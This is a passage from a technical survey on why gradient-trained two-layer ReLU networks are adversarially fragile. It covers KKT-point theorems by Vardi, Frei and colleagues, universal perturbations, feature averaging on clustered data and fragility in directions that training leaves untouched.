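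Smoothness on the training set also does not guarantee robust accuracy on new data, and Bubeck and Sellke left the link between the two as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows why noise makes the gap unavoidable. If a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has mean squared error $R$ on the training set, its training error under perturbations of length up to $r$ is at most $(\sqrt R+Lr)^2$, which is small for a smooth function that fits well. On new examples, the error with or without perturbations cannot fall below the noise level $\sigma^2$. A large, smooth network that has memorised noisy labels can therefore be robust around every training example and still do badly on new ones.

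Shmalo's bound gives another reason why width alone may not help. The bound depends on the number of different hyperplanes along which the network bends, so neurons that switch on along the same hyperplane count only once. A network with a million neurons that share ten hyperplanes has the same lower bound as a network with ten neurons. Extra neurons can lower the bound only if training spreads them over different hyperplanes.

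## The view that gradient descent prefers fragile networks: nearly orthogonal data

Vardi and colleagues proved that when training examples are nearly orthogonal, gradient flow converges to a fragile network, regardless of its width. They also proved that subtracting a single short vector from any positive training example, or adding the same vector to any negative one, flips the network's prediction.

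### A larger margin with a smaller robust radius

The example behind the theorem uses networks A and B from the comparison of the two margins. Both fit the $d$ training inputs $x_i=\sqrt d\,e_i$, half with each label, where $e_i$ has a 1 in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Network A has hidden weights $2x_j/d$ and biases of $-1$, and network B has hidden weights $x_j/d$ and no biases. In 10,000 dimensions, A withstands any perturbation of length up to 50, while a perturbation of length 2.83 can flip a label in B.

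The perturbation that defeats network B is easy to write down. For a positive example it is

$$z=\frac4d\sum_{j:\,y_j=-1}x_j .$$

The sum of each negative neuron rises from 0 to $4/d$. There are $d/2$ of these neurons, so together they subtract 2 from the output, which drops from 1 to $-1$. The vector $z$ has length $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ in any dimension, and half of $z$ brings the output to zero.

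The earlier comparison of the two weight vectors, $2d+4$ against $d+1$ in squared length, understates how strongly the parameter-space margin favours B. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its output weight by the same number, the network computes the same function. The weight vector is shortest when the two layers are in balance, meaning that $\|(w_j,b_j)\|=|v_j|$ for every neuron, and every KKT point has this property. A neuron then contributes $2|v_j|\|(w_j,b_j)\|$ to the squared length, where the norms are those before balancing. For $d=10{,}000$ this gives

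$$\text{A: }\ 10{,}000\cdot2\sqrt{1+\tfrac4{10{,}000}}\approx20{,}004,\qquad \text{B: }\ 10{,}000\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{10{,}000}}=200 .$$

Network B therefore has a hundred times the parameter-space margin of network A. Nearly all of A's length comes from its biases. Its hidden weights alone, balanced in the same way, would give a length of 400.

This example is only an illustration. It has $d$ training points, about three times as many as the theorem allows, and network B is not a KKT point. At a KKT point, the coefficients of the training inputs in $w_j$ must add up to the bias $b_j$. In network B, only $x_j$ contributes to $w_j$, so the bias would have to be nonzero.

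### The theorem

Take $m$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ and let $p$ be the largest value of $|x_i\cdot x_j|$ over pairs of different inputs. Each class must make up at least a fraction $c$ of the examples, and the dataset must satisfy

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

Now take any two-layer ReLU network whose weights are a KKT point of the margin problem. Vardi and colleagues proved that there is a vector

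$$z=\eta\sum_{i=1}^m y_ix_i,\qquad \eta>0,\qquad \|z\|=O\!\left(\frac1c\sqrt{\frac dm}\right),$$

such that the network's output is at most $-1$ at $x_i-z$ for every positive example and at least $1$ at $x_i+z$ for every negative one.

The theorem holds for any width, any starting weights and any pattern of labels, as long as neither class is too small. If gradient flow brings the total loss below the threshold $\ell(0)$, it converges in direction to a KKT point. Every KKT point gives a fragile network, including the true maximum of the parameter-space margin.

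The best possible robust radius is of order $\sqrt d$, and the perturbation is shorter by a factor of order $\sqrt m$. With more examples, the guaranteed perturbation is shorter, but the size condition limits how many examples there can be. If the inputs are exactly or almost perpendicular, $p$ is of order 1 and $m$ can grow in proportion to $d$. The perturbation then has a length of order 1 in any dimension. For inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, $p$ is of order $\sqrt d$, so the dataset can have only about $\sqrt d$ examples and the perturbation has a length of about $d^{1/4}$, all up to logarithmic factors.

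For random inputs, the condition allows only small datasets. In 1,000 dimensions, the largest inner product among six random inputs is typically about 63, so the condition allows only five examples. In a million dimensions, it allows roughly 90.

### A case that can be solved exactly

For perpendicular inputs it is possible to write down a KKT point and measure its robustness. Let there be $m$ examples $x_i=\sqrt d\,e_i$, half of each class, and give the network one positive and one negative neuron. Up to a common factor, set

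$$w_+=\sum_{y_i=1}x_i-s\sum_{y_i=-1}x_i,\qquad w_-=\sum_{y_i=-1}x_i-s\sum_{y_i=1}x_i,\qquad b_+=b_-=sd,$$

with $s=m/(2d+m)$. At an example of its own class, each neuron has the sum $d+sd$. At an example of the other class, its sum is $-sd+sd=0$, exactly on the threshold, where the theory allows any slope between 0 and 1. With slope $s$ there, and with suitable scaling, all the KKT conditions hold. Further neurons with zero weights do not disturb them, so this solution exists at every width from two upwards.

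Write $u=\sum_iy_ix_i$ for the signed sum of the examples, and move a positive example from $x_i$ to $x_i-\eta u$. The positive neuron's sum falls and the negative neuron's sum rises by the same amount. The score falls from 1 to $1-\eta m$, so it reaches zero at $\eta=1/m$. Because $u$ has length $\sqrt{md}$, that is a perturbation of length

$$\frac{\sqrt{md}}m=\sqrt{\frac dm},$$

and no shorter perturbation in any direction can flip the label. With 2,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, which the theorem allows, the robust radius is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. One neuron per example would give 50.

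The hidden layer has made the network no more robust than a linear classifier could be. For a linear classifier $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|=1$, the distance from example $x_i$ to the boundary is $|w\cdot x_i|$. For perpendicular inputs, the squares of these distances add up to at most $d$, so the smallest distance is at most $\sqrt{d/m}$.

For two examples, however, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is half the distance between them, which is the best any classifier can achieve. This agrees with the two-point example of Smorodinsky and colleagues, who proved that the only KKT direction has its boundary halfway between the points. Once the loss has fallen below the threshold, gradient flow therefore converges to the most robust network possible. This means gradient flow is not biased toward fragility as such, but it ends at a network that uses the same few directions for all the examples, and that network becomes more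 fragile as examples are added.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on the fact that the KKT conditions build every neuron out of training examples. Write $a_{ij}=|v_j|\lambda_i\sigma'_{ij}$, which is never negative. For a neuron with a positive output weight, the conditions become

$$w_j=\sum_ia_{ij}\,y_ix_i,\qquad b_j=\sum_ia_{ij}\,y_i ,$$

and for a neuron with a negative output weight both right-hand sides change sign. The bias behaves like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. An example therefore contributes $a_{ij}(d+1)$ to the neuron's sum at that example itself, and at most $a_{ij}(p+1)$ at any other example. Let $A_j=\sum_ia_{ij}$ be the neuron's total coefficient.

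**All training examples lie exactly on the margin.** Suppose some example has a score above 1. Its multiplier $\lambda_i$ is then zero, so it does not appear in any neuron, and its whole score comes from the small overlaps with other examples. Let $\alpha$ be the largest value of $\sum_j|v_j|a_{lj}$ for any example $l$, with the sum taken over neurons of one sign. The score is at most $m(p+1)\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must exceed $1/(m(p+1))$.

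Let $r$ be the example with this largest coefficient, and say that the neurons in question are positive. If $r$ is a negative example, its own contribution pushes those neurons' sums down at $x_r$. They can be active there only if the overlaps with other examples make up for it, which would require

$$\alpha(d+1)\le m(p+1)\alpha\le\tfrac13\alpha(d+1),$$

and that is impossible. If $r$ is a positive example, its own contribution dominates and its score is at least

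$$\alpha(d+1)-2m(p+1)\alpha\ \ge\ \tfrac13\alpha(d+1)\ >\ \frac{d+1}{3m(p+1)}\ \ge\ 1 .$$

But an example with a score above 1 has a zero multiplier, so its coefficient would be zero and could not be the largest. Both cases lead to a contradiction. The 3 in the size condition comes from this step.

Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for ordinary gradient descent with a finite step size. On nearly orthogonal data, all the training scores become equal in the limit when the weights are scaled to a fixed length. Their networks have fixed output weights and no biases, and the paper does not prove that the ReLU network reaches a KKT point, so the fragility theorem does not automatically apply.

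**Neurons of the example's own class do not gain.** Move a positive example $x_i$ to $x_i-\eta u$. For every training example $q$,

$$y_qx_q\cdot u=d+\sum_{l\ne q}y_qy_l\,x_q\cdot x_l\ \ge\ d-mp ,$$

which is positive under the size condition. A positive neuron is a sum of the vectors $y_qx_q$ with non-negative coefficients, so $w_j\cdot u\ge A_j(d-mp)$. The move can only lower its sum, and the positive neurons add no more to the output than before.

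**Neurons of the opposite class gain at least 2.** By the same calculation, the sum of every negative neuron rises by at least $\eta A_j(d-mp)$. That has no effect on the output while the sum is still below zero, and this is exactly what makes network A robust. A KKT point cannot keep its neurons far below the threshold in this way. If neuron $j$ is inactive at $x_i$, then $a_{ij}=0$, and the neuron's sum there consists only of small overlaps, so it is at least $-(p+1)A_j$. A first move of size

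$$\eta_1=\frac{p+1}{d-mp}$$

therefore brings every negative neuron up to its threshold or beyond.

From that point on, a further move of size $\eta_2$ lowers the output by at least $\eta_2(d-mp)\sum_j|v_j|A_j$, where the sum covers the negative neurons. Those same neurons have to give every negative training example a score of 1. There are at least $cm$ such examples, and Vardi and colleagues deduce that the sum is at least $cm/(d+1)$, up to a factor close to 1. An $\eta_2$ of order $1/(cm)$ is then enough to lower the output from 1 to $-1$. The argument for negative examples is the same with the signs reversed.

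Since $\eta_1$ is at most of order $1/m$ and $u$ has a length of order $\sqrt{md}$, the whole perturbation has a length of order $\sqrt{d/m}/c$. With the explicit values, the constant is about 4.4 in the worst case, which gives a length of about $9\sqrt{d/m}$ for evenly balanced classes. In the solved case with 2,000 examples, the proof's formula gives a length of 10.3, but the output reaches $-1$ at a length of 4.5.

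### One perturbation for all examples and all networks

In the proof, the effect of the perturbation on a neuron's sum depends only on $w_j\cdot u$, not on the starting example, and $w_j\cdot u$ is positive for every positive neuron and negative for every negative neuron. The size of the step depends only on $d$, $m$, $p$ and $c$. The same vector therefore works on every training example, and on every network to which gradient flow might converge on that dataset. An attacker who has the training data can compute this vector without seeing the network.

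Experiments had found counterparts of both properties before the theorem was proved. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built a single perturbation by going through 10,000 training images and adding, for each image that still kept its label, the smallest change that would flip it. They limited the perturbation's length to 2,000, while the average image had a length of about 50,000. Added unchanged to 50,000 new images, the perturbation changed the labels of 82% to 90% of them, depending on which of six image classifiers they attacked. When they instead limited the change in each pixel to 10, with pixel values running up to about 250, a perturbation computed for one classifier changed between 39% and 74% of the labels given by another.

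The theorem reproduces only part of this. Its perturbation needs a different sign for each class, so the guarantee that a fixed vector flips examples covers only one class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found several nearly perpendicular universal perturbations for the same network, which suggests that real networks have many weak directions. The theorem identifies one such direction and does not establish whether there are others.

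Transfer between networks also has a simpler explanation in the linear case. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, considered all the linear classifiers that separate a given dataset. The one with the largest margin has a weight vector $w^*=\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i$, with $\alpha_i\ge0$ and $\sum_i\alpha_iy_i=0$. For any other separating classifier $w\cdot x+b$,

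$$w\cdot w^*=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)>0,$$

because every score in the sum is positive. Moving a positive example against $w^*$ therefore lowers its score under every one of these classifiers. Charles and colleagues extended this to two-layer ReLU networks with non-negative output weights, for examples of the negative class. But they count a direction as adversarial if the label flips at any distance along it, however large. Vardi and colleagues showed that the distance is short, and they covered both classes and output weights of either sign.

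A different kind of universal direction appears when all the data lies in a low-dimensional subspace. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, one direction perpendicular to the subspace can flip the label of any data point in it. The perturbation works in a similar way, by increasing the output of neurons with negative output weights but not that of neurons with positive ones. But here the weakness comes from the random initialization. Gradient descent changes the hidden weights only along the training inputs, so their components perpendicular to the data keep their starting values.

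None of this explains why some perturbations in the 2013 experiments also misled networks trained on a separate half of the data. The vector $u$ is the signed sum of one training set. If the inputs and labels are random, the signed sums of two separate training sets are nearly perpendicular, so the theorem gives no reason to expect perturbations to transfer between networks trained on them.

### What happened in experiments

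Vardi and colleagues tested the prediction on much larger datasets than the theorem covers. They drew inputs uniformly from the sphere in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ between 100 and 1,000, and labelled them at random. The number of examples was $d^{0.5}$, $d^{0.8}$, $d$, $d^{1.2}$ or $d^{1.5}$, which ranges from 32 to about 31,600 for $d=1{,}000$.

Vardi and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons until the exponential loss fell below $10^{-30}$. They started with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and raised it by 10% every 100 steps. At a fixed learning rate, training would have taken something like $10^{30}$ steps, because Kou and colleagues proved that the loss on nearly orthogonal data falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps.

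Even then, the scores of the examples on the margin are not exactly equal, so they counted an example as on the margin if its score was within 10% of the lowest. With $d^{0.5}$ examples, all of them were on the margin, and with the larger datasets at least 92% were. They then took the signed sum of the margin examples and measured how far they had to move in that direction to flip the network's predictions on all of them at once. The distance was well below $\sqrt d$ for every dataset size.

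In a second set of runs, with as many examples as dimensions, they varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, and the distance barely changed.

These second runs, with 1,000 examples and 8,000 neurons, are better evidence that gradient descent prefers fragile networks. The network is more than wide enough for the robust construction with one neuron per example, but training still does not find it or anything like it. In the runs with 31,600 examples and 1,000 neurons, the network is too narrow for that construction, so its fragility could be due to its size. All the runs measure distance along a single direction, which gives only an upper limit on the robust radius, so a wider network could in principle differ from a narrower one in other directions.

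### Why extra neurons do not help

The most detailed account of what the neurons do comes from a close relative of the ReLU. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small constant $\gamma$ instead of setting them to zero. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, studied two-layer networks of this kind without biases and with fixed output weights. They proved that on nearly orthogonal data every KKT point has the following structure:

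- Every training example has a score of exactly 1.
- All neurons with a positive output weight are identical, and so are all those with a negative one.
- The decision boundary is flat and passes through the origin.

A network with a million neurons therefore ends up with only two distinct neurons. For perpendicular inputs, the bound for linear classifiers applies directly, so the robust radius is at most $\sqrt{d/m}$ at any width, which is 1 when the number of examples $m$ equals the dimension $d$.

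In this setting, the only KKT point is the global maximum of the parameter-space margin. Gradient flow therefore maximises the margin, and the resulting network is fragile because of this objective, not because gradient flow fails to reach the maximum.

The evidence for the ordinary ReLU is less complete. Kou and colleagues measured the spread of the neurons by the *stable rank* of the weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. The stable rank is 1 if the neurons all lie along one line, and it grows as they spread evenly over more directions. They proved that for nearly orthogonal data, the stable rank stays below a constant that does not depend on the width. For exactly orthogonal data, it tends to about 2 in both the positive and the negative group of neurons.

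The neurons do not always collapse like this on real images. Frei, Vardi and their co-authors trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10 from the default starting weights, and its stable rank never fell below 74. With smaller starting weights, the stable rank quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. The theorem does not apply to CIFAR-10, which has far more training images than dimensions. But the experiment shows that the starting weights can matter a great deal in practice, even though they do not affect the theorem's conclusion.

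### Larger datasets and new examples

Vardi and colleagues partly lifted the limit on the dataset's size in a corollary. Examples with a score above 1 don't appear in the equations for the weights, so the network is the same combination of examples it would be without them. Only the examples exactly on the margin therefore need to meet the theorem's conditions. There can be any number of other examples, and they can form clusters and have other lengths. But the corollary guarantees a perturbation only for the examples on the margin, and the perturbation's length depends on how many of them there are.

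Frei and colleagues note in a footnote to their later paper on clustered data that it is unclear in advance when this assumption is likely to hold. The experiments suggest that it usually fails for random data. At least 92% of the examples were on the margin. For the largest dataset, that means about 29,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, whereas the condition allows about five. The corollary therefore cannot explain the fragility seen in those runs. Vardi and colleagues conjecture that the size condition is mostly an artefact of their proof and that a much weaker one would suffice.

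The theorem also covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and only perturbations of training examples. Robustness should be easier to achieve on examples the network has already seen, so failure there is a strong negative result. But an attacker usually perturbs new inputs, and with random labels a new input has no correct label. Frei and colleagues extended the argument to data in which the cluster centres, rather than the individual examples, are nearly perpendicular. In that case new inputs do have correct labels, and the training set can be much larger than the dimension.

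## The same view for clustered data: fragility on new examples and in finite time

The extension to new examples by Frei and colleagues rests on a simple model of clustered data.

### The cluster model

From here on, $k$ is the number of clusters. Cluster $q$ has a centre $\mu_q$ of length $\sqrt d$ and a label $y_q$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. To draw an example, pick a cluster uniformly at random and add Gaussian noise to its centre:

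$$x=\mu_q+\xi,\qquad y=y_q,$$

where each coordinate of $\xi$ has standard deviation $\nu\le1$. The noise has a length of about $\nu\sqrt d$, so at $\nu=1$ an example lies as far from its own centre as the centre lies from the origin. The clusters remain easy to tell apart, because random noise in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the centres and to other noise. Two examples from the same cluster have an inner product close to $d$, and two examples from different clusters have roughly the inner product of their centres.

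Let $p$ be the largest value of $|\mu_q\cdot\mu_r|$ over pairs of different centres, and let $\tau=4\nu\sqrt d\,\ln d$, which bounds what the noise adds to these inner products. Frei and colleagues assume that

$$k\,(p+\tau+1)\ \le\ \frac{d-\tau+1}{10}.$$

If the centres are random and $\nu=1$, this condition allows about $\sqrt d$ clusters, up to logarithmic factors. If the centres are perpendicular and $\nu=1/\sqrt d$, so that each cluster has a radius of about 1, it allows nearly $d$ clusters, again up to logarithmic factors. Because of the constants, the second case allows only 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions. With $\nu=1$, even two perpendicular clusters need more than about 1.4 million dimensions to satisfy the condition.

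The assumption also makes the problem easy for a linear classifier. If $u=\sum_q y_q\mu_q$ is the signed sum of the centres, then the sign of $u\cdot x$ is the correct label for almost every example. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, including cases where no linear classifier works.

### Accurate on new examples, and fragile there

A robust network for this data needs only one neuron per cluster:

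$$w_q=\frac{4\mu_q}{d},\qquad b_q=-2,\qquad v_q=y_q .$$

This is the construction with one neuron per example, but using cluster centres instead of the training inputs. With high probability, a new example activates only its own cluster's neuron, whose sum is about 2, and no perturbation of length up to $\sqrt d/8$ changes the label. The network works on new examples because each neuron responds to a whole cluster rather than one training point.

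Training leads elsewhere. Suppose that the training set has at least $k\ln^2d$ examples, which makes it very likely that every cluster appears. Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the training set, every KKT point of the margin problem has two properties:

- It labels almost all new examples correctly.
- There is a vector $z=\eta u$ with $\eta>0$ and
$$\|z\|=O\!\left(\frac1c\sqrt{\frac dk}\right)$$
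such that moving a new example $x$ to $x-yz$ almost always flips the network's label. Here $c$ is the fraction of clusters in the smaller class.

As before, the result holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as gradient flow brings the loss below the threshold. The training set can be far larger than the dimension, but not exponentially large. With exponentially many examples, the noise would carry some of them close to centres of the other class, and the network would have to fit effectively wrong labels.

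For the 26 small clusters in 10,000 dimensions, 2,206 training examples are enough, and the bound on the error rate for new examples is below $10^{-14}$. The robustness guarantee is vacuous at that size, because the explicit formula in the proof gives a perturbation of length 450 and the centres are only 141 apart. Even with perpendicular centres, negligible noise and equal classes, the formula gives about $18\sqrt{d/k}$, which is less than half the distance between two centres, $\sqrt{d/2}$, only when there are more than about 650 clusters. The true length is probably much shorter. When each cluster is a single point and the centres are perpendicular, the KKT point from the previous section has a robust radius of exactly $\sqrt{d/k}$, which is about 20 for 26 clusters.

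The theorem therefore describes how fragility grows with the number of clusters, $k$. With two or three clusters, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is still of order $\sqrt d$, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a fragile network. With $\sqrt d$ clusters, it guarantees an adversarial perturbation of order $d^{1/4}$.

Frei and colleagues compare the network trained by gradient flow with the nearest-neighbour rule, a very simple classifier that gives each input the label of the closest training example. If each cluster has a radius of about 1, both methods label new examples correctly, but the nearest-neighbour rule is far more robust. It withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, because a perturbed input stays closest to its own cluster until it has moved a large part of the way to another.

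The result also gives a reason why perturbations transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset, which the theorem for nearly orthogonal data could not explain. The vector $u$ now depends only on the cluster centres, which both halves share, so the same perturbation works against networks trained on either half.

### Why every cluster adds to the fragility

The linear classifier $f(x)=\frac1d\,u\cdot x$ shows the basic effect. On nearly perpendicular clusters its score is about 1. It is sensitive to all $k$ centres at once, so its weight vector $u/d$ has a length of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, and a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/k}$ brings the score to zero. The robust network has a score of about 2, and near each example its output changes only along one centre, with a slope of $4/\sqrt d$ that doesn't depend on $k$.

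The proof shows that a KKT point shares this sensitivity, although it is a nonlinear network. It adds up, for each cluster $q$ of the positive class, how much the cluster's examples contribute to the positive neurons:

$$S_q=\sum_{i\ \text{in cluster}\ q}\ \ \sum_{j:\,v_j>0}\lambda_i\,v_j^2\,\sigma'_{ij}.$$

For negative clusters, the corresponding sum is over the negative neurons. An example's own cluster $q$ adds roughly $S_q\,d$ to its score.

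**No cluster can contribute too much.** If the largest of these sums were well above $1/d$, every training example in that cluster would have a score above 1, giving the same contradiction as in the proof for nearly orthogonal data. More precisely, each sum is at most $1.25/(d-\tau+1)$.

**Every cluster must contribute a minimum amount.** Every training example needs a score of at least 1. Because the clusters are nearly perpendicular, examples from all the other clusters together contribute at most $1/8$. The example's own cluster must therefore contribute at least $7/8$, so $S_q$ is at least $0.875/(3d+\tau+1)$.

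The largest and smallest contributions thus differ by a factor of less than five, which is enough for the network to classify new examples accurately. For a new positive example, its own cluster adds at least 0.27 to the output and the other clusters subtract at most 0.25, so the output is positive.

The same balance makes the network fragile. As in the earlier proof, a short first move of a positive example against $u$ brings every negative neuron up to its threshold. After that, the output falls by order $ck$ for each unit of $\eta$, because all the negative clusters contribute and there are at least $ck$ of them. The output at a new example is at most 2, so an $\eta$ of order $1/(ck)$ is enough to bring it to $-1$. Since $u$ has length of order $\sqrt{kd}$, the whole perturbation has length of order $\frac1c\sqrt{d/k}$.

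This proof uses only the totals for each cluster, so unlike the earlier proof, it does not need every training example to lie exactly on the margin.

### Feature averaging

The argument shows that the network as a whole responds to all the centres, but it does not describe the individual neurons. In the simplest network of this kind, each neuron points along the average of all the cluster centres of one class. Li, Pan and colleagues named this solution in *Feature Averaging* (2024).

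The $d$ perpendicular inputs from the comparison of networks A and B show why such a solution is attractive to an algorithm that favours short weight vectors. Treat each input $x_i=\sqrt d\,e_i$ as a cluster without noise, and use one neuron for each class, with no biases:

$$\Phi(x)=\sigma\!\Big(\frac1d\sum_{y_i=1}x_i\cdot x\Big)-\sigma\!\Big(\frac1d\sum_{y_i=-1}x_i\cdot x\Big).$$

At a positive training input the first neuron outputs $d/d=1$ and the second outputs 0, so every training score is 1. Each hidden weight vector has length $\frac1d\sqrt{\frac d2\cdot d}=\frac1{\sqrt2}$. When the two layers are balanced, each neuron adds $2/\sqrt2=\sqrt2$ to the squared length of $\theta$, for a total of $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ in any dimension.

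Moving a positive input from $x_i$ to $x_i-\eta u$, where $u=\sum_iy_ix_i$ has length $d$, lowers the first neuron's output by $\eta d/2$ and raises the second neuron's by the same amount. The total reaches zero at $\eta=1/d$, a perturbation of length 1. No shorter perturbation can do this, because the slope of $\Phi$ is at most 1 everywhere. For $d=10{,}000$ the three networks compare as follows.

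| | Hidden neurons | Squared length of $\theta$, layers balanced | Shortest perturbation that brings the output to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 10,000 | 20,004 | 50 |
| Network B | 10,000 | 200 | 1.41 |
| Averaging network | 2 | 2.83 | 1 |

The averaging network has about 7,000 times the parameter-space margin of network A but one fiftieth of its robust radius. Its weight vector is short because the inputs share neurons. For $N$ perpendicular inputs of one class, $N$ separate neurons without biases add $2N/\sqrt d$ to the squared length, while one shared neuron adds $2\sqrt{N/d}$. Biases can shorten the weight vector a little further. For these inputs, the two-neuron KKT point from the previous section has a squared length of 2.45, and its robust radius is also 1.

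Min and Vidal conjectured that training a wide two-layer ReLU network without biases on perpendicular clusters with little noise leads to the averaging network. If gradient flow starts from small enough random weights and runs for long enough, the trained network should be close to a multiple of the averaging network at every point of the sphere. They also proved that $\sqrt{d/k}$ is the critical radius of the averaging network on such data. With high probability over a new example, the network withstands every perturbation slightly shorter than this, but some slightly longer perturbation makes it misclassify the example.

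In an experiment with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal trained 2,000 neurons from starting weights with a standard deviation of $10^{-7}$. The neurons that contributed most to the output pointed along the two class averages. The evidence for the conjecture was partly numerical, and their theorems about training covered only the early phase, when the weights are still small.

### Fragile after a finite number of steps

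Results about KKT points describe the limit of infinite training, which gradient descent may approach very slowly. In the two-point example of Smorodinsky and colleagues, for almost every starting point, the distance between the robust radius and its limit shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. A network could in principle stay robust for a long time before it gets near a fragile limit.

Li and colleagues ruled this out for one version of the cluster model, and in doing so proved a version of Min and Vidal's conjecture. They analysed gradient descent with a finite step size $r$, stopped after $T$ steps. For any $T$ between about $1/r$ and a limit that grows roughly like $e^{\sqrt k}$, the following holds with high probability:

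- The network labels all but a vanishing fraction of new examples correctly.
- Every positive neuron has nearly the same weight vector,
$$w\approx\frac gd\sum_{q:\,y_q=1}\mu_q ,$$
and every negative neuron has the corresponding sum over the negative clusters. The number $g$ is the same for all neurons. The error in $w$ is much shorter than $1/\sqrt d$, and the biases are close to zero.
- For almost every new example, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ makes the label wrong. If the classes have equally many clusters, the explicit perturbation has length $4\sqrt{d/k}$.

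The theorem has many more conditions than the result about KKT points:

- The centres are exactly perpendicular and equally long, the noise has $\nu=1$, and the numbers of positive and negative clusters differ by at most a constant factor.
- Training changes only the hidden weights and biases. The output weights stay fixed at $\pm1/m$, where $m$ is the number of neurons of each sign and is of order $k$.
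- The dimension is at least of order $k^{10}$, and the number of training examples $n$ is at least of order $k^7$.
- The step size is at most of order $1/d^2$, and the starting weights are random and very small.

For ten clusters, $k^{10}$ is ten billion, so the theorem is far from any practical dataset. It also differs from the original conjecture, in which both layers train and the step size is infinitely small. Li and colleagues note that their powers of $k$ may not be tight.

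### How the neurons come to point at the average

The starting weights are tiny, so at the first step the network's output is close to zero everywhere and the loss has nearly the same slope at every example. Gradient descent moves a positive neuron towards the positive examples on which it is active and away from the negative examples on which it is active. A random neuron is active on some examples from every cluster, because the noise is as long as the centres and each cluster has many examples. The first step therefore adds some of every positive centre to every positive neuron.

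Li and colleagues' main simulation had ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 training examples and five neurons of each sign. The step size was 0.001 and the starting weights had a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$. Here, the first step raises a positive neuron's sum at each positive centre by about 0.015, while the starting weights typically contribute less than 0.001, so the random start hardly matters after one step. Li and colleagues proved that from then on every positive neuron is active on every positive training example, and that its output on negative examples stays close to zero.

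**The scores stay close.** Since all the positive neurons are active on the same positive examples, they receive almost the same updates. An example with a lower score has a steeper loss, so it changes the weights more and its score catches up. Li and colleagues proved that the gap between any two training scores stays below a bound that shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, so all examples contribute about equally to the updates. The clusters also contain about the same number of examples, so every centre of a class appears in the neuron's weights with nearly the same coefficient, $g$.

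**The average grows and the noise stays small.** As the scores rise, the slope of the loss falls roughly like $e^{-g}$, so $g$ grows like $\ln(rt)$ after $t$ steps. The theorem starts at about $1/r$ steps because $g$ has reached a constant size by then. The noise in the examples also enters the weights, but each noise vector comes from a single example, while about $n/k$ examples push the weights along each centre. The noise vectors are also nearly perpendicular to each other, so their sum is only about $\sqrt{k/n}$ times as long as the sum of the centres.

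Nothing in this process makes a neuron specialise, which Min and Vidal attribute to the shape of the ReLU. While the weights are small, every example that activates a neuron pulls on its direction with the same strength, whatever the angle between them. A neuron that starts close to one centre is therefore also drawn towards the others. A different activation function, or labels that identify the clusters, can change this, as the next section explains.

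The trained network is nearly linear around each example in the directions that matter for the attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy blamed such near-linearity for adversarial examples. Here it results from training, even though the network could have represented a robust, strongly nonlinear function.

### Measuring the alignment

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by measuring the cosine of the angle between each neuron's weight vector and each cluster centre. A neuron pointing along the average of five perpendicular centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ with each of them and 0 with the other five. A neuron pointing along a single centre has a cosine of 1 with that centre and 0 with the rest.

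After 100 steps of the main simulation, each neuron was about equally aligned with all five centres of its own class and much less with the other five. This simulation is well outside the theorem's range, which for ten clusters would require a step size of about $10^{-7}$ and millions of examples. Li and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. The averaging persisted with up to 50,000 training examples, with noise half or twice as strong relative to the centres, and with centre lengths from 0.6 to 1.4 times the original. It also persisted when the centres overlapped slightly, but the largest cosine they tried was only 0.009.

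Li and colleagues tried step sizes up to 0.01 and starting weights with standard deviations up to 0.001, and concluded that averaging requires both to be small. Larger starting weights may still not produce a robust network. The theorem about KKT points holds for any starting weights, so a network trained by gradient flow can end up sensitive to all the centres together even if its individual neurons do not average cleanly.

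They also looked for averaging on CIFAR-10. They merged its ten classes into two groups of five and took a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, already trained on the ten original classes. They replaced its last layer with a two-layer ReLU network of 30 neurons and trained only these two layers on the merged classes. They used the mean internal representation of each original class as a cluster centre. The new neurons again aligned with all five centres of their group. However, the earlier training had already sorted the images into clusters. The experiment therefore supports the theory for the last layers of a network that receive clustered inputs, but leaves open whether averaging occurs when a network learns from pixels.

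### Weights that training never touches

Feature averaging makes a network fragile along directions it has learned, but a network can also be fragile along directions in which it has learned nothing. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi studied this second kind of fragility for data in a low-dimensional subspace.

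Suppose the subspace has $d-\ell$ dimensions, which leaves $\ell$ directions perpendicular to it. The random initial weights that remain in those directions after training don't affect the network's output on the data, but they do affect it when a perturbation moves an input out of the subspace.

The networks here have $m$ hidden neurons in total and no biases. The output weights stay fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$, and each hidden weight starts with variance $1/d$, a common choice in practice. Melamed and colleagues proved that if $a$ of the neurons are active at a point of the subspace, the slope of the network in the perpendicular directions is, with high probability, at least

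$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{2m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{d}} .$$

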